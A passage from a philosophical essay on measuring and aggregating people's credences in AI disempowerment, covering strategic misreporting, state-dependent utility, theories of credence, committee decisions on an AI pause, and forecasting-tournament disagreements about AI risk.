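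Advocacy gives a forecaster another reason to misreport. Her dread of disempowerment doesn't distort ordinary bets, but it can distort a public forecast, because the forecast might change what happens. Suppose a well-known scientist puts the probability of disempowerment at 20%, but thinks that saying 40% would frighten governments into reducing the risk by one in a million. If avoiding disempowerment is worth $100 million to her, the exaggeration is worth $100. Under a quadratic rule with a maximum payment of $100, it would reduce her expected payment by only 100 × (0.4 − 0.2)² = $4. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and fears heavy regulation could have an equally good reason to understate the risk.

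Wishful and fearful thinking are harder to correct because they change the belief itself. A person who can't bear the thought of extinction may convince herself that its probability is 1% and report that number honestly. Paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to think harder, but it can't make her report more honest.

Experiments suggest that much misreporting of political beliefs is cheerleading for one's party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked Americans factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently. Small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid people a little for admitting they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80%.

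Stakes can also shift what people sincerely expect. George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), gave students the same file on a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit and assigned each to argue for one side. Those on the motorcyclist's side expected the judge to award about $14,500 more than their opponents did, even though everyone could earn a bonus for an accurate guess. In a later version, the gap was about $18,600 when students knew their side before reading the file and $6,900 when they learned it afterwards. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from how people read the evidence.

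The evidence for simple wishful thinking is weaker. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found little evidence that people overrate the chance of an outcome just because they would gain from it. Fear may have a stronger effect. In a study of Americans after the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues found that people gave higher estimates of future risks after a task designed to make them afraid than after one designed to make them angry.

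None of these experiments concerned AI, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on AI catastrophe. The direction of the bias also isn't obvious, because researchers who build AI systems have reasons to hope their work is safe, while safety researchers' careers depend on the danger being real.

### Checks an interviewer can run

An interviewer can ask related questions and check whether the answers are consistent. For example, the probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability by 2050. Someone who puts AI extinction at 2%, and at 6% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, can't consistently give artificial general intelligence by 2070 more than a one in three chance, since a third of 6% already accounts for the whole 2%. Inconsistent answers show that at least one number needs more thought, but consistent answers may still be dishonest, because a campaigner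 can work out a consistent set of exaggerated numbers. They may also be distorted by differences in the value of money across outcomes, since distorted implied probabilities can still add up to 100%.

The interviewer can also test whether wording affects the answers by asking half of a group for the chance that humans lose control and the other half for the chance that they keep it. Splitting the group stops people from subtracting their first answer from 100%. If the averages are 20% and 65%, they add up to 85% instead of 100%, so the wording has moved the answers by 15 percentage points, though the interviewer can't tell which version is closer to what people think.

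The question's format can have a far larger effect. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. That would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. The examples printed with the question may have caused part of the difference. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody in the discussion could say how much smaller.

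The interviewer can also check whether a forecaster is calibrated on questions with known answers, so that events she calls 20% likely happen about a fifth of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 2022 tournament, in which 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

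Even a much longer forecasting record might not settle the question. Among 100 independent events, the chance that none happens is 5% if each has a true probability of 3%, and 68% if each has a true probability of 0.38%. Telling these probabilities apart takes on the order of a hundred comparable cases, but human extinction can happen at most once. A forecaster may also be honest about mathematics competitions, where she has no cause to promote, and still exaggerate the risk she has spent her career trying to reduce.

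## Whether a person has a definite credence in such outcomes

Bets, imagined lotteries, proxies and direct questions are all ways of trying to measure a person's credence, and they can fail for two reasons. She may have a definite credence that the method can't identify (non-identification), or there may be no fact about which probability she holds (indeterminacy). If we know only that a room's area is 12 square metres, we can't work out its length, but it has a length that we could measure with a tape. If we can't say how many clouds are in the sky, looking more closely might not help, because nothing settles where one cloud ends and the next begins.

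Take the woman who says that disempowerment has a probability of 20% but bets as if it were about 2% (2.4%, to be exact). The theorem about state-dependent utility shows that her bets fit credences of 2.4%, 20% and 71% equally well, depending on how much of its value a dollar loses when humans lose control. It doesn't show whether her credence is like the length of the room or like the number of clouds. To get from the theorem to indeterminacy, we need an extra premise:

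A person's credence is nothing over and above the pattern of her choices.

If this is true, two descriptions that imply all the same choices are equally accurate, and no fact makes 20% correct and 71% mistaken. If it is false, one description may be true and the others false, even though we can't tell which from her bets.

The premise is a stronger claim than it may look. As Baccelli notes, economists can require every psychological concept to correspond to observable choices without reducing the concept to those choices. Likewise, a doctor may refuse to diagnose a disease in a patient without symptoms and still think the disease is more than its symptoms.

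Whether the woman has a definite credence also depends on which choices count. Her bets, together with the choices she would make if a machine gave human control and disempowerment an even chance, single out a credence of 20%. Baccelli accepts that we can read some preferences of this kind as choices a person would make if she had different beliefs. But we need to know what it is to have a credence of one half before we can say what she would choose, so these choices can't explain what a credence is. Someone who holds the premise can either count only real choices and accept that credences are wildly indeterminate, or count imagined ones too and give up on defining credence by choice.

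### Probability as a convention

Some decision theorists aren't troubled by this. Tsakas attributes to early theorists the view that treating utility as state-independent is just a normalisation, a convenient way to split each product of probability and utility into two factors. The resulting probability may differ from what the person believes, but that doesn't affect predictions of her bets. On a stricter version of this view, she has no actual belief for it to differ from, because we observe only preferences, and probabilities have meaning only within a model of them. *Realism and representations in decision theory* quotes the philosopher Patrick Maher, who similarly called attributions of probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences".

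On the modest version, 2.4% is a good summary of how the woman bets, and we don't need to ask whether she believes it. On the strict version, 2.4% is her probability by convention, and when she says 20% she reports nothing that could show the convention is wrong.

Tsakas objects that people often want to know a belief for reasons other than predicting choices. Suppose the paralysed man in Tsakas's example has an employer who will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and who wants to rely on the wife's opinion. She puts the chance at 10%, but an employer who follows the convention will infer 90% from her bets and extend the contract. A defender of the modest version can reply that nobody should have used the number this way. The strict version implies that the employer wanted to know something that doesn't exist, which is hard to believe when he could have asked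 her.

Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, takes a position close to the strict one. He argues that there are betting rates, but no numerical measure of pure belief, free of attitudes to money. In a passage Baccelli quotes, Nau says that true probability makes sense only as a primitive, a concept we don't define in other terms, "revealed by unsubstantiated verbal reports". Baccelli takes him to favour relying on such reports. Given Nau's case for betting rates, the remark may be closer to a warning that we would have to rely on them if we insisted on true probabilities.

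For Nau, the woman's 2.4% is real because it is the rate at which she trades dollars between the two states, whereas we have only her word for the 20%. Betting rates can serve many of the purposes of probabilities. They add up to 100%, and they rise and fall with her own odds when news arrives, provided the news doesn't change the value of money. But "unsubstantiated" is too harsh a word for her 20% if she can explain how she reached it and revises it sensibly.

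### Belief as a cause of choice

Realists think a credence is a psychological state in its own right, which helps cause a person's choices. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He might think it will probably rain but not care whether he gets wet. If such a monk is possible, a credence can't be a pattern of preferences. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief should be a primitive concept, and unlike Nau, they want to build the theory of rational belief and decision on it.

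Someone this detached can still have beliefs. Many people are in the monk's position about extinction. No prize would matter to them afterwards, yet they have opinions about how likely it is, argue about them and sometimes change their minds.

James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) uses judgements of likelihood as well as preferences. This helps when preferences alone fit more than one probability, as Jeffrey and Bolker found they can. In the earlier example, the woman's preferences fitted any probability of a bad future from 12% to 60%. If she also judges the good future more likely than the bad one, her probability of the bad future must be below 50%, and enough comparisons with other events would narrow it to a single number.

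A realist holds that at most one of the three descriptions of the woman's bets is true. If she is honest and knows her own mind, it is the one with 20%. Tsakas also assumes that people have actual beliefs, but points out that his proxy method doesn't depend on this. Anyone who rejects the assumption can treat the number the method recovers as a parameter in a larger model of choice, so a successful experiment with proxies would not prove realism.

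### Same bets, different minds

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a difficulty for realists in 2000. Take the woman's credences of 0.2 and 0.8, multiply each by nine and add one, which gives 2.8 and 8.2. Now change the rule for valuing a bet as well, so that she multiplies each utility by the new number and then subtracts the utility again. Since

(9p + 1) × u − u = 9 × p × u

every bet is worth nine times what it was before, and she makes the same choices. A realist has to say whether these strange numbers describe different beliefs.

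Edward Elliott argues in *Realism and representations in decision theory* that they don't, and compares credence to length. We normally add the lengths of two planks when we join them end to end. But we could write 2 metres as 10², or 100, and 3 metres as 10³, or 1,000, and multiply them instead. The result, 100,000, is 10⁵ and stands for 5 metres. Only the notation has changed. Similarly, 0.2 and 2.8 can express the same credence, and a realist needn't think the woman has the number 0.2 written somewhere in her head.

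State-dependent utility makes more than a notational difference, according to Elliott. Suppose one description gives a person a credence of 2.4% in disempowerment and assigns $100 a utility of 100 in either state. Another gives her a credence of 20% and assigns $100 a utility of 100 under human control and 10 after a loss of control. No change of notation could turn the first description into the second, because it would have to rewrite the same 100 as both 100 and 10. Both descriptions predict the same bets, but in the first she thinks disempowerment improbable, while in the second she thinks it fairly likely and expects money to be nearly useless if it happens.

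The same bets also fit a woman who gives disempowerment 20% and values money equally in both states, but underweights small chances and overweights large ones. She treats 20% as 2.4% and 80% as 97.6%. On the usual interpretation, Elliott counts this as yet another psychology. We could identify it by offering her a one in five chance of winning a prize on a roulette wheel, which she would also undervalue, whereas the woman who merely expects money to lose its value under AI rule would not.

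This argument assumes realism, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that all three descriptions are ways of writing down the same preferences. Zynda suggested, as a compromise, treating as real only what all the adequate descriptions have in common, which he thought would include the order in which a person ranks events by likelihood. But if we admit descriptions with state-dependent utility, they disagree even about that order. The woman thinks human control more likely than disempowerment if her credence in disempowerment is 20%, but less likely if it is 71%.

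### The most reasonable interpretation

Interpretivists hold that a person's beliefs and desires are whichever ones make the best sense of her. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis asks how we could work out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from the physical facts about him. Lewis requires that the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl give him good reasons for what he does. His principle of charity adds that they should be, as far as possible, the ones Karl ought to have, given the life he has led.

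Suppose the woman has read widely about AI, says 20% to both friends and strangers, and turns down bets that pay less than 40 to 1. If we assign her a credence of 2.4%, we must suppose that she is lying or is wrong about what she believes. If we assign her 71%, we must explain why she understates her fears and expects money to become almost worthless. If we assign her 20%, she means what she says and reasonably doubts that she could spend money in a world that humans don't control. An interpretivist will therefore choose a credence of about 20%, although her bets alone would fit the other two equally well. But if 18% and 22% explain what she says and does equally well, there is no fact about which of them she holds.

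The weakness of this approach is that interpreters disagree about what is reasonable. An interpreter who thinks no sensible person could put disempowerment at 20% may decide she can't really believe it. Charitable interpreters are supposed to take account of her evidence, not simply credit her with their own opinions. That works well when the evidence points clearly one way, but experts on AI who have read the same arguments still give probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more. What she says should probably count for more here than the interpreter's view of what she ought to think.

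### Probability as a measure of caring

Wei Dai and others on the forum LessWrong have discussed a more radical view, that probabilities over possible worlds partly measure how much a person cares about those worlds. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists several possible meanings for such probabilities. On the usual account, only one possible world is real and the probabilities express beliefs about which one it is. On another, all possible worlds are real and the probabilities express how much one cares about each.

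The argument begins with the fact that probability affects a decision only after we multiply it by utility, so a weight for how much a person cares about each world could have the same effect. Evidence rules out worlds that don't match what she has seen, but it doesn't determine how she should weight the worlds before she has seen anything. If the weights are beliefs, she seems to need a reason for thinking one world more likely to be real than another, and it is hard to see what that reason could be. If they are values, it matters less that they are arbitrary, because people may care about whatever they like.

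Suppose the woman and a sceptic have the same evidence, but their starting weights lead her to 20% and him to 2%. On the usual account, they disagree about what will happen. On the caring view, worlds where humans lose control and worlds where they don't are all real, and the sceptic gives less weight than the woman does to what happens in the worlds where humans lose control. The view also makes separating the woman's credence from her scale factor seem less important. Her bets depend only on their product, and if both express what she cares about, there is little reason to insist on one way of dividing it.

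The main objection is that beliefs should fit the facts, while what a person cares about need not. If the woman came to care ten times as much about people living under AI rule, she would have reason to do more for them, but not to think she is more likely to become one of them. On this view, someone who cared only about worlds in which AI goes well could ignore every warning without making a mistake. A defender can reply that most of us care about worlds where warnings are usually reliable, and that caring weights respond to evidence in the same way as probabilities. This explains why we heed warnings, but not why ignoring them would be a mistake. The view also depends on the claim that all possible worlds are real. If only one future will happen, whether humans lose control in it doesn't depend on what anyone cares about.

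### What evidence and reasoning add

Two pieces of news can have the same effect on the woman's bets for different reasons. The inspectors' alarm might triple her odds on disempowerment. Alternatively, governments might find a way to protect human savings even after a loss of control, which would make a dollar three times as useful to her in that state without changing how likely it is.

| | Credence she states | Scale factor | Probability implied by her bets | Value to her of a dollar saved |
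|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 20% | 0.1 | 2.4% | 82 cents |
| After the alarm | 43% | 0.1 | 7.0% | 61 cents |
| After the protection of savings | 20% | 0.3 | 7.0% | 86 cents |

She makes the same bets on disempowerment in the last two rows, but the alarm gives her a reason to save less and the protection of savings gives her a reason to save more. Only the alarm changes what she says about the future, and it should also change her answers to related questions, such as whether her children will live under AI rule.

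A sceptic could still describe her as believing 2.4% at the start, if he allowed the alarm to change her values as well as her beliefs. Tsakas follows the usual assumption that information changes a rational person's beliefs but not her values. In his 2022 example, the wife's credence that her husband will recover rises from 10% to 70% when she learns that he received the drug, but a dollar is still worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't. This assumption need not always hold, but it is usually more believable that the news changed one thing than that it changed several things that happen to offset each other.

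A person's reasoning provides further evidence of whether she has a credence. The woman may have reached 20% by adding 5% for a sudden takeover to 15% for a gradual loss of control. If a friend points out that she counted some scenarios twice, she will lower her estimate, although she has learned nothing new about AI and her attitude to money hasn't changed. This suggests that she already had a credence and corrected it.

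Together, these signs make it reasonable to say that a thoughtful and honest person who states 20% believes something close to 20%, however she bets. They don't show that she believes 20% rather than 19%, and many people who answer surveys have done no such reasoning. Members of the public give estimates of the probability of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. That makes it hard to believe that most of them had a definite credence before anyone asked, and it is better evidence of indeterminacy than the theorem is.

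### When a person has no exact number

An interviewer can look for this kind of indeterminacy with DeGroot's wheel. Suppose he shades 20% of it, and the woman can't say whether the pointer stopping in the shaded part is more likely than humans losing control. She may find them equally likely, or she may have no view. He then shades another 1%. If she had found them equally likely, she should now say the pointer stopping in the shaded part is more likely. If she still can't say, and becomes sure only when he has shaded less than 10% or more than 30%, it is more accurate to say that her credence is between 10% and 30% than that it is 20%.

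In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau studies people who can't rank every pair of options. He gives several reasons why an observer might need a set of probabilities to describe such a person. The observer may know only some of the person's preferences, in which case the set reflects the observer's ignorance and the person may still have an exact credence. Or the person may be unable to make distinctions fine enough to have one.

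A woman might consider any probability of disempowerment from 10% to 30% reasonable. If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not humans lose control, she will stake $100 on disempowerment for winnings above $900, refuse for winnings below $233, and have no settled preference in between. If a dollar is worth only a tenth as much to her if humans lose control, these limits rise to $9,000 and $2,333. An observer who overlooked this difference would infer a range of 1.1% to 4.1% from her bets, which contains none of the probabilities she considers reasonable. Observers therefore have to correct for the value of money even if they measure a range instead of a single probability.

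Uncertainty about values can make this harder. Nau discusses an example from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that we can apply to a woman torn between two outlooks. On one, she gives disempowerment a probability of 10% and values a certain prize at 0.1, on a scale from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. On the other, she gives disempowerment 30% and values the prize at 0.4. On each outlook, the prize is worth the same whether or not humans lose control. But if she averages the expected utilities from the two outlooks, she gets a credence of 20% and a prize worth about 0.33 if humans lose control and about 0.23 if they don't. The values differ because she values the prize more on the outlook where she thinks disempowerment is more likely. She would describe her state of mind better by giving both outlooks, each with its own credence and values.

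### Vague events and unforeseen possibilities

A person can also be unsure what number to give because the event is vaguely described. Suppose the woman puts the chance that nobody can switch off the main AI systems at 14%, and the chance that governments could do so only by causing a famine at 12%. She has exact credences in both, but her probability that "humans lose control" is 14% on a strict reading and 26% on a loose one. A more neutral and precise description would remove the range. Or the interviewer could ask how likely a panel of judges is to say that humans have lost control. If she thinks the judges would say so in half of the famine cases, her answer is 14% + 6% = 20%.

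Unforeseen possibilities are harder to deal with. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds*, comments on an article by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne that treats humanity's possible protections against AI as a series of layers, all of which must fail for disaster to occur. Someone with no idea whether any of four layers would hold might give each an even chance of failing and arrive at 1/16, or about 6%. Grossi argues that the probability of doom in such a state of ignorance is higher than one might first think, because of how the layers are related. He adds that every estimate is subject to state-space uncertainty (not knowing all the ways the world could turn out) and option uncertainty (not knowing exactly what an option would lead to).

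A yes-or-no question about whether humans keep control covers every possible future, including those nobody has imagined, but the woman's reasoning may not. Her 20% is the sum of her probabilities for a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, and she may have missed another route to disempowerment or a safeguard that would prevent the ones she knows about. She can adjust her total for this, but she has few comparable cases from which to judge how much, or even in which direction. If she finds anything from 15% to 30% defensible, she has a better reason for giving a range than someone who simply doesn't want to be wrong.

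Option uncertainty affects the bets more than the belief. The woman may have no clear idea what $500 would buy after a loss of control, so any scale factor from 0.05 to 0.5 seems reasonable to her. An observer who sees her bet at 2.4% could then infer any credence from 33% down to 4.8%. She might still be quite settled on 20%, since she can know how likely she thinks an event is without knowing what money would be worth afterwards.

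Expecting to change one's mind is not in itself a reason to give a range. If the woman thinks a year of study is equally likely to leave her at 10% or 30%, her credence now should be 20%. A range is better when she can't weigh the possibilities against each other, or when she can't distinguish 20% from 15% or 25% using the wheel. If the range comes from a vague word or two competing outlooks, it helps to say which meaning or outlook gives each end. For example, "14% if nobody can switch the systems off, 26% if we also count cases where it would cause a famine" is more informative than "14% to 26%".

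## Using the numbers in joint decisions and disputes

A person who is deciding only for herself can often ignore which credence is really hers. Take the woman who puts disempowerment at 20% and expects a dollar to lose nine tenths of its value if it happens. She can invest $1,000 in an account that will return $1,050 whatever happens, or in a fund that will return $1,300 but only if humans keep control. The fund is worth 0.8 × 1,300 = 1,040 to her and the account 0.82 × 1,050 = 861, so she should choose the fund. Her adviser might instead describe her as someone who gives disempowerment 2.4% and values dollars equally in both states. The fund is then worth 1,268 and the account 1,050, so the fund is better by the same proportion. Every other pair of credence and utility that fits her preferences leads to the same choice, as long as her options stay fixed and don't affect which state occurs.

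A minister who wants to combine her opinion with his own values needs to know which credence is hers. Suppose a safety programme would remove the risk of disempowerment for $5 billion, and he would pay $50 billion to avoid an otherwise certain disempowerment. The programme is worth $10 billion to him if the risk is 20%, but only $1.2 billion if it is 2.4%. If her credence is 20% and he infers 2.4% from her bets, he will reject a programme that is worth twice its price to him.

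### Two advisers who want the same pause

The minister could ask his advisers what they would do, instead of what they believe. Anna and Ben both tell him that they would accept a pause in AI development of up to two years if it removed the risk of disempowerment. They have different reasons. Anna's credence in disempowerment is 5%, and she thinks it would be as bad as a 40-year delay in the benefits of AI. Ben's credence is 40%, but he expects people to live fairly comfortably under AI rule and thinks it would be only as bad as a five-year delay. The longest pause each would accept is their credence multiplied by their loss:

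Anna: 0.05 × 40 = 2 years

Ben: 0.40 × 5 = 2 years

If the minister thinks disempowerment would be as bad as a 20-year delay, he should accept a pause of up to one year using Anna's credence, or up to eight years using Ben's. Their advice is identical, so it doesn't help him choose between these limits. If he weights their credences equally, he gets a credence of 22.5% and should accept a pause of up to four and a half years, which is longer than either of them recommended.

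Implied probabilities can also mislead a group that wants to pool its opinions. Suppose one forecaster has a credence of 20% in a loss of control and expects dollars to lose nine tenths of their value after it, while another has a credence of 2.4% and expects no change. They will make the same bets, so both have an implied probability of 2.4%. Averaging their implied probabilities gives 2.4% and makes them appear to agree, but the average of their credences is 11%.

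### Agreement that would not survive a discussion

If Anna and Ben sit on a committee voting on a one-year pause, both will vote for it. Economists usually treat such unanimity as decisive. Under the Pareto principle, if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Philippe Mongin objects that the Pareto principle treats two kinds of agreement alike. People may share both a preference and the reasons for it, or they may share the preference for conflicting reasons. He calls the second kind spurious unanimity and argues that it gives a group no good reason to follow its members' shared preference. The objection is strongest under uncertainty, where people can disagree about both probabilities and utilities and still rank the options the same way.

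Anna and Ben's agreement is of this kind. If Ben adopted Anna's credence of 5%, the longest pause he would accept would fall to three months, and he would vote against a one-year pause. If Anna adopted Ben's 40%, she would accept a pause of up to 16 years. They would still agree on a one-year pause only if they settled on a shared credence of at least 20%.

Some choices are unanimous only because people hold different beliefs. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Similarly, suppose two countries are deciding whether to race each other to build advanced AI or agree to slow down. Each values winning the race at 10, losing it at −20 and slowing down at 0, and each gives itself an 80% chance of winning. The race is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 to each of them, so both prefer to race. But only one can win. If both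 gave the first country the same probability p of winning, the first would want to race only if p was above two thirds, and the second only if p was below one third. No value of p meets both conditions, so they agree to race only because at least one of them is badly wrong about its chances.

A defender of the Pareto principle could reply that a committee should not overrule a choice that all its members knowingly make. Whether this is right seems to depend on the committee's purpose. Broome (1991), in *Weighing goods*, calls the Pareto principle an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links what individuals prefer with what is good overall. He would instead link preferences with what should come about, as democracy does, or link what is good for individuals with what is good overall. If Anna and Ben's committee exists to carry out its members' wishes, their votes for a pause are enough. If it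 exists to find the best policy, it should ask for their reasons, since at least one of them has the probability wrong.

### Why averaging does not produce a compromise

The committee might try to act like a single rational person, with one credence and one set of values somewhere between Anna's and Ben's. The obvious method is to average their credences and values separately, which gives a credence of 22.5% and a loss of 22.5 years. The committee should then accept a pause of up to 0.225 × 22.5 = 5.06 years, although neither member would accept more than two. Under this method, it should approve a four-year pause even though both members would vote against it.

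Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If Ben's weight is w and Anna's is 1 − w, the longest pause the committee should accept is

2 + w(1 − w) × (0.40 − 0.05) × (40 − 5) years

The extra term disappears only if one person has all the weight, or if everyone has the same credence or the same values. Geometric averages come closer, with a credence of 15.8% and a loss of 14.1 years, but using them still leads to a recommendation of up to 2.23 years.

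If the committee chose a different pair of numbers, such as a credence of 20% and a loss of 10 years, it would get the right answer for the pause (0.2 × 10 = 2) but the wrong answer for some other decisions. Suppose that, once a pause has removed the original risk, a company proposes a limited release of its AI system. If the system would have been safe all along, the release brings the benefits of AI three years sooner, with a 10% chance that humans lose control in another way, such as through misuse. If the system would have been dangerous, the engineers find out in time, but the repairs cause a five-year delay.

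| | Credence that the system is dangerous | Loss from disempowerment | Value of the limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 40 | 0.95 × (3 − 4) − 0.05 × 5 = −1.2 |
| Ben | 40% | 5 | 0.6 × (3 − 0.5) − 0.4 × 5 = −0.5 |
| Compromise | 20% | 10 | 0.8 × (3 − 1) − 0.2 × 5 = +0.6 |

Anna rejects the release because she thinks misuse would be terrible, and Ben rejects it because he thinks the system is quite likely to be dangerous. Under the compromise, misuse is less bad than Anna thinks and danger is less likely than Ben thinks, so the release is acceptable.

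Any other intermediate pair fails for some choice. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) shows that if everyone's valuations are linear and everyone agrees on at least one comparison (here, that a shorter delay is better), a group that always respects unanimity must value each option at a weighted average of its members' valuations. The committee's credence, as applied to simple bets, must therefore be a weighted average of Anna's and Ben's, and its loss, as applied to risks with a known chance, must be an average with the same weights. But as the formula shows, using those two averages together gives the wrong answer for the pause.

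Letting the committee's utility depend on the state would stop it from contradicting its members in choices like the pause and the limited release, but would give it values that neither member holds. With equal weights, it could have a credence of 22.5% that the system is dangerous and treat disempowerment as a loss of 8.9 years if the system is dangerous and 26.5 years if it is safe. Neither member thinks that disempowerment by misuse would be three times as bad as disempowerment by a dangerous system. The difference would show up in the imagined lotteries that reveal a person's scale factors. If a machine gave the two states equal chances, Anna and Ben would both rather prevent disempowerment in the dangerous state and receive a small bonus than prevent it in the safe state, but the committee would choose the opposite.

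In *Shared Preferences and State-dependent Utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991) extended an earlier result about two people with state-independent utilities. The extension covers state-dependent utilities that are identifiable, meaning that each person's preferences are rich enough to reveal them. They found that a compromise which respects unanimity and maximises expected utility exists only under very restrictive conditions. State-dependence therefore gives a group no general way to reconcile two people once an observer can separate their beliefs from their values.

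This seems less worrying if Mongin is right. Anna rejects the four-year pause because she thinks disempowerment is unlikely, and Ben rejects it because he thinks disempowerment would be tolerable. A committee that trusts Ben's judgement of the risk and Anna's judgement of the loss would value the pause at 0.4 × 40 = 16 years, and it could reasonably overrule them. But it would have to defend a policy that no member wanted, and it would need a reason for trusting each of them on only one question.

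### A test for the source of a disagreement

Anna and Ben can find out where they differ by changing one thing at a time and seeing whose choice moves. First they need to agree on what counts as disempowerment and on what a pause would achieve. They then say how long a pause they would accept under several suppositions:

| Supposition | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 2 years |
| Evidence halves the odds of disempowerment | 1.03 years | 1.25 years |
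| Evidence multiplies the odds by ten | 13.8 years | 4.3 years |
| AI successors would flourish | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| The chance of disempowerment is known to be 20% | 8 years | 1 year |

Halving the odds lowers Anna's credence from 5% to 2.6% and Ben's from 40% to 25%. If the proposed pause lasts 14 months, both supported it before the evidence and only Ben supports it afterwards. His credence falls by a smaller proportion because it started higher. More generally, if evidence multiplies the odds by k, the longest acceptable pause is multiplied by

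k / (1 + (k − 1) × p)

where p is the person's credence before the evidence. An observer who knows k can work back to p without knowing the loss.

Strong evidence of danger is the most useful kind to suppose, because errors in Anna's answer then have less effect on the credence the observer infers. If the supposed evidence halves the odds, an answer that is a month too long will lead the observer to infer a credence of about 20% instead of 5%. If it multiplies the odds by ten, an error of a year will only move the inferred credence to about 4% or 6%.

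The fourth supposition is about values. Anna's loss comes mostly from her fear that AI rule would leave the future empty, so learning that AI successors would flourish might cut it from 40 to 10. Ben's loss comes from people losing their say over their own lives, which the news doesn't change. People who regard AI successors as descendants will react more like Anna, and people whose loyalty is to humanity will react more like Ben. The last supposition removes their disagreement about the facts, so the remaining gap between eight years and one comes entirely from their values.

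The test can fail if news about values is also news about probabilities. AI systems that would build a flourishing civilisation might be less inclined to seize power, so the news might lower Anna's credence in a takeover. If her credence fell to 1.25% and her loss stayed at 40, her limit would also drop to half a year. The interviewer should therefore ask her to suppose that successors would flourish but that a takeover is as likely as before. The test can also fail if people disagree about whether the pause would work, because this can look like a disagreement about values. If Ben expects a pause to remove only half the risk, his two-year limit implies a loss of ten years, not five.

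More seriously, the inference from evidence assumes that a year's delay is equally bad in both states. Suppose Ben thinks a delay matters only a tenth as much if the system would have been dangerous, perhaps because he expects the technology to be less useful in that case even after a pause has made it safe. The observer will then infer from his answers that his probability of danger is 6%, when it is actually 40%. Ordinary bets are distorted in the same way, and the observer again needs an imagined lottery to correct the error.

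### Sceptics and worriers on AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why. The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, debating online and holding video calls. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists, recruited with the help of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

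The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this without reference to lost potential, as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. They also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or pushes people's average rating of their own lives below 4 out of 10. The medians were:

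| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Any of the broader bad outcomes before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of them between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Any of them between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
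| Any of them in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't explain very well why forecasts changed so little, because the two groups could summarise each other's arguments.

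In theory, discussion should have narrowed the disagreement more. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Aumann's theorem that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current ones. The assumption of identical priors is doubtful and seems to have been false here. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Small shifts in belief are also common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had worked with their opponents and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

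The gap between 0.12% and 20% is mostly a disagreement about what will happen, since the definition of the catastrophe depends little on values. The similar totals over a thousand years suggest that much of this disagreement is about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard this displacement as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its definition of an AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

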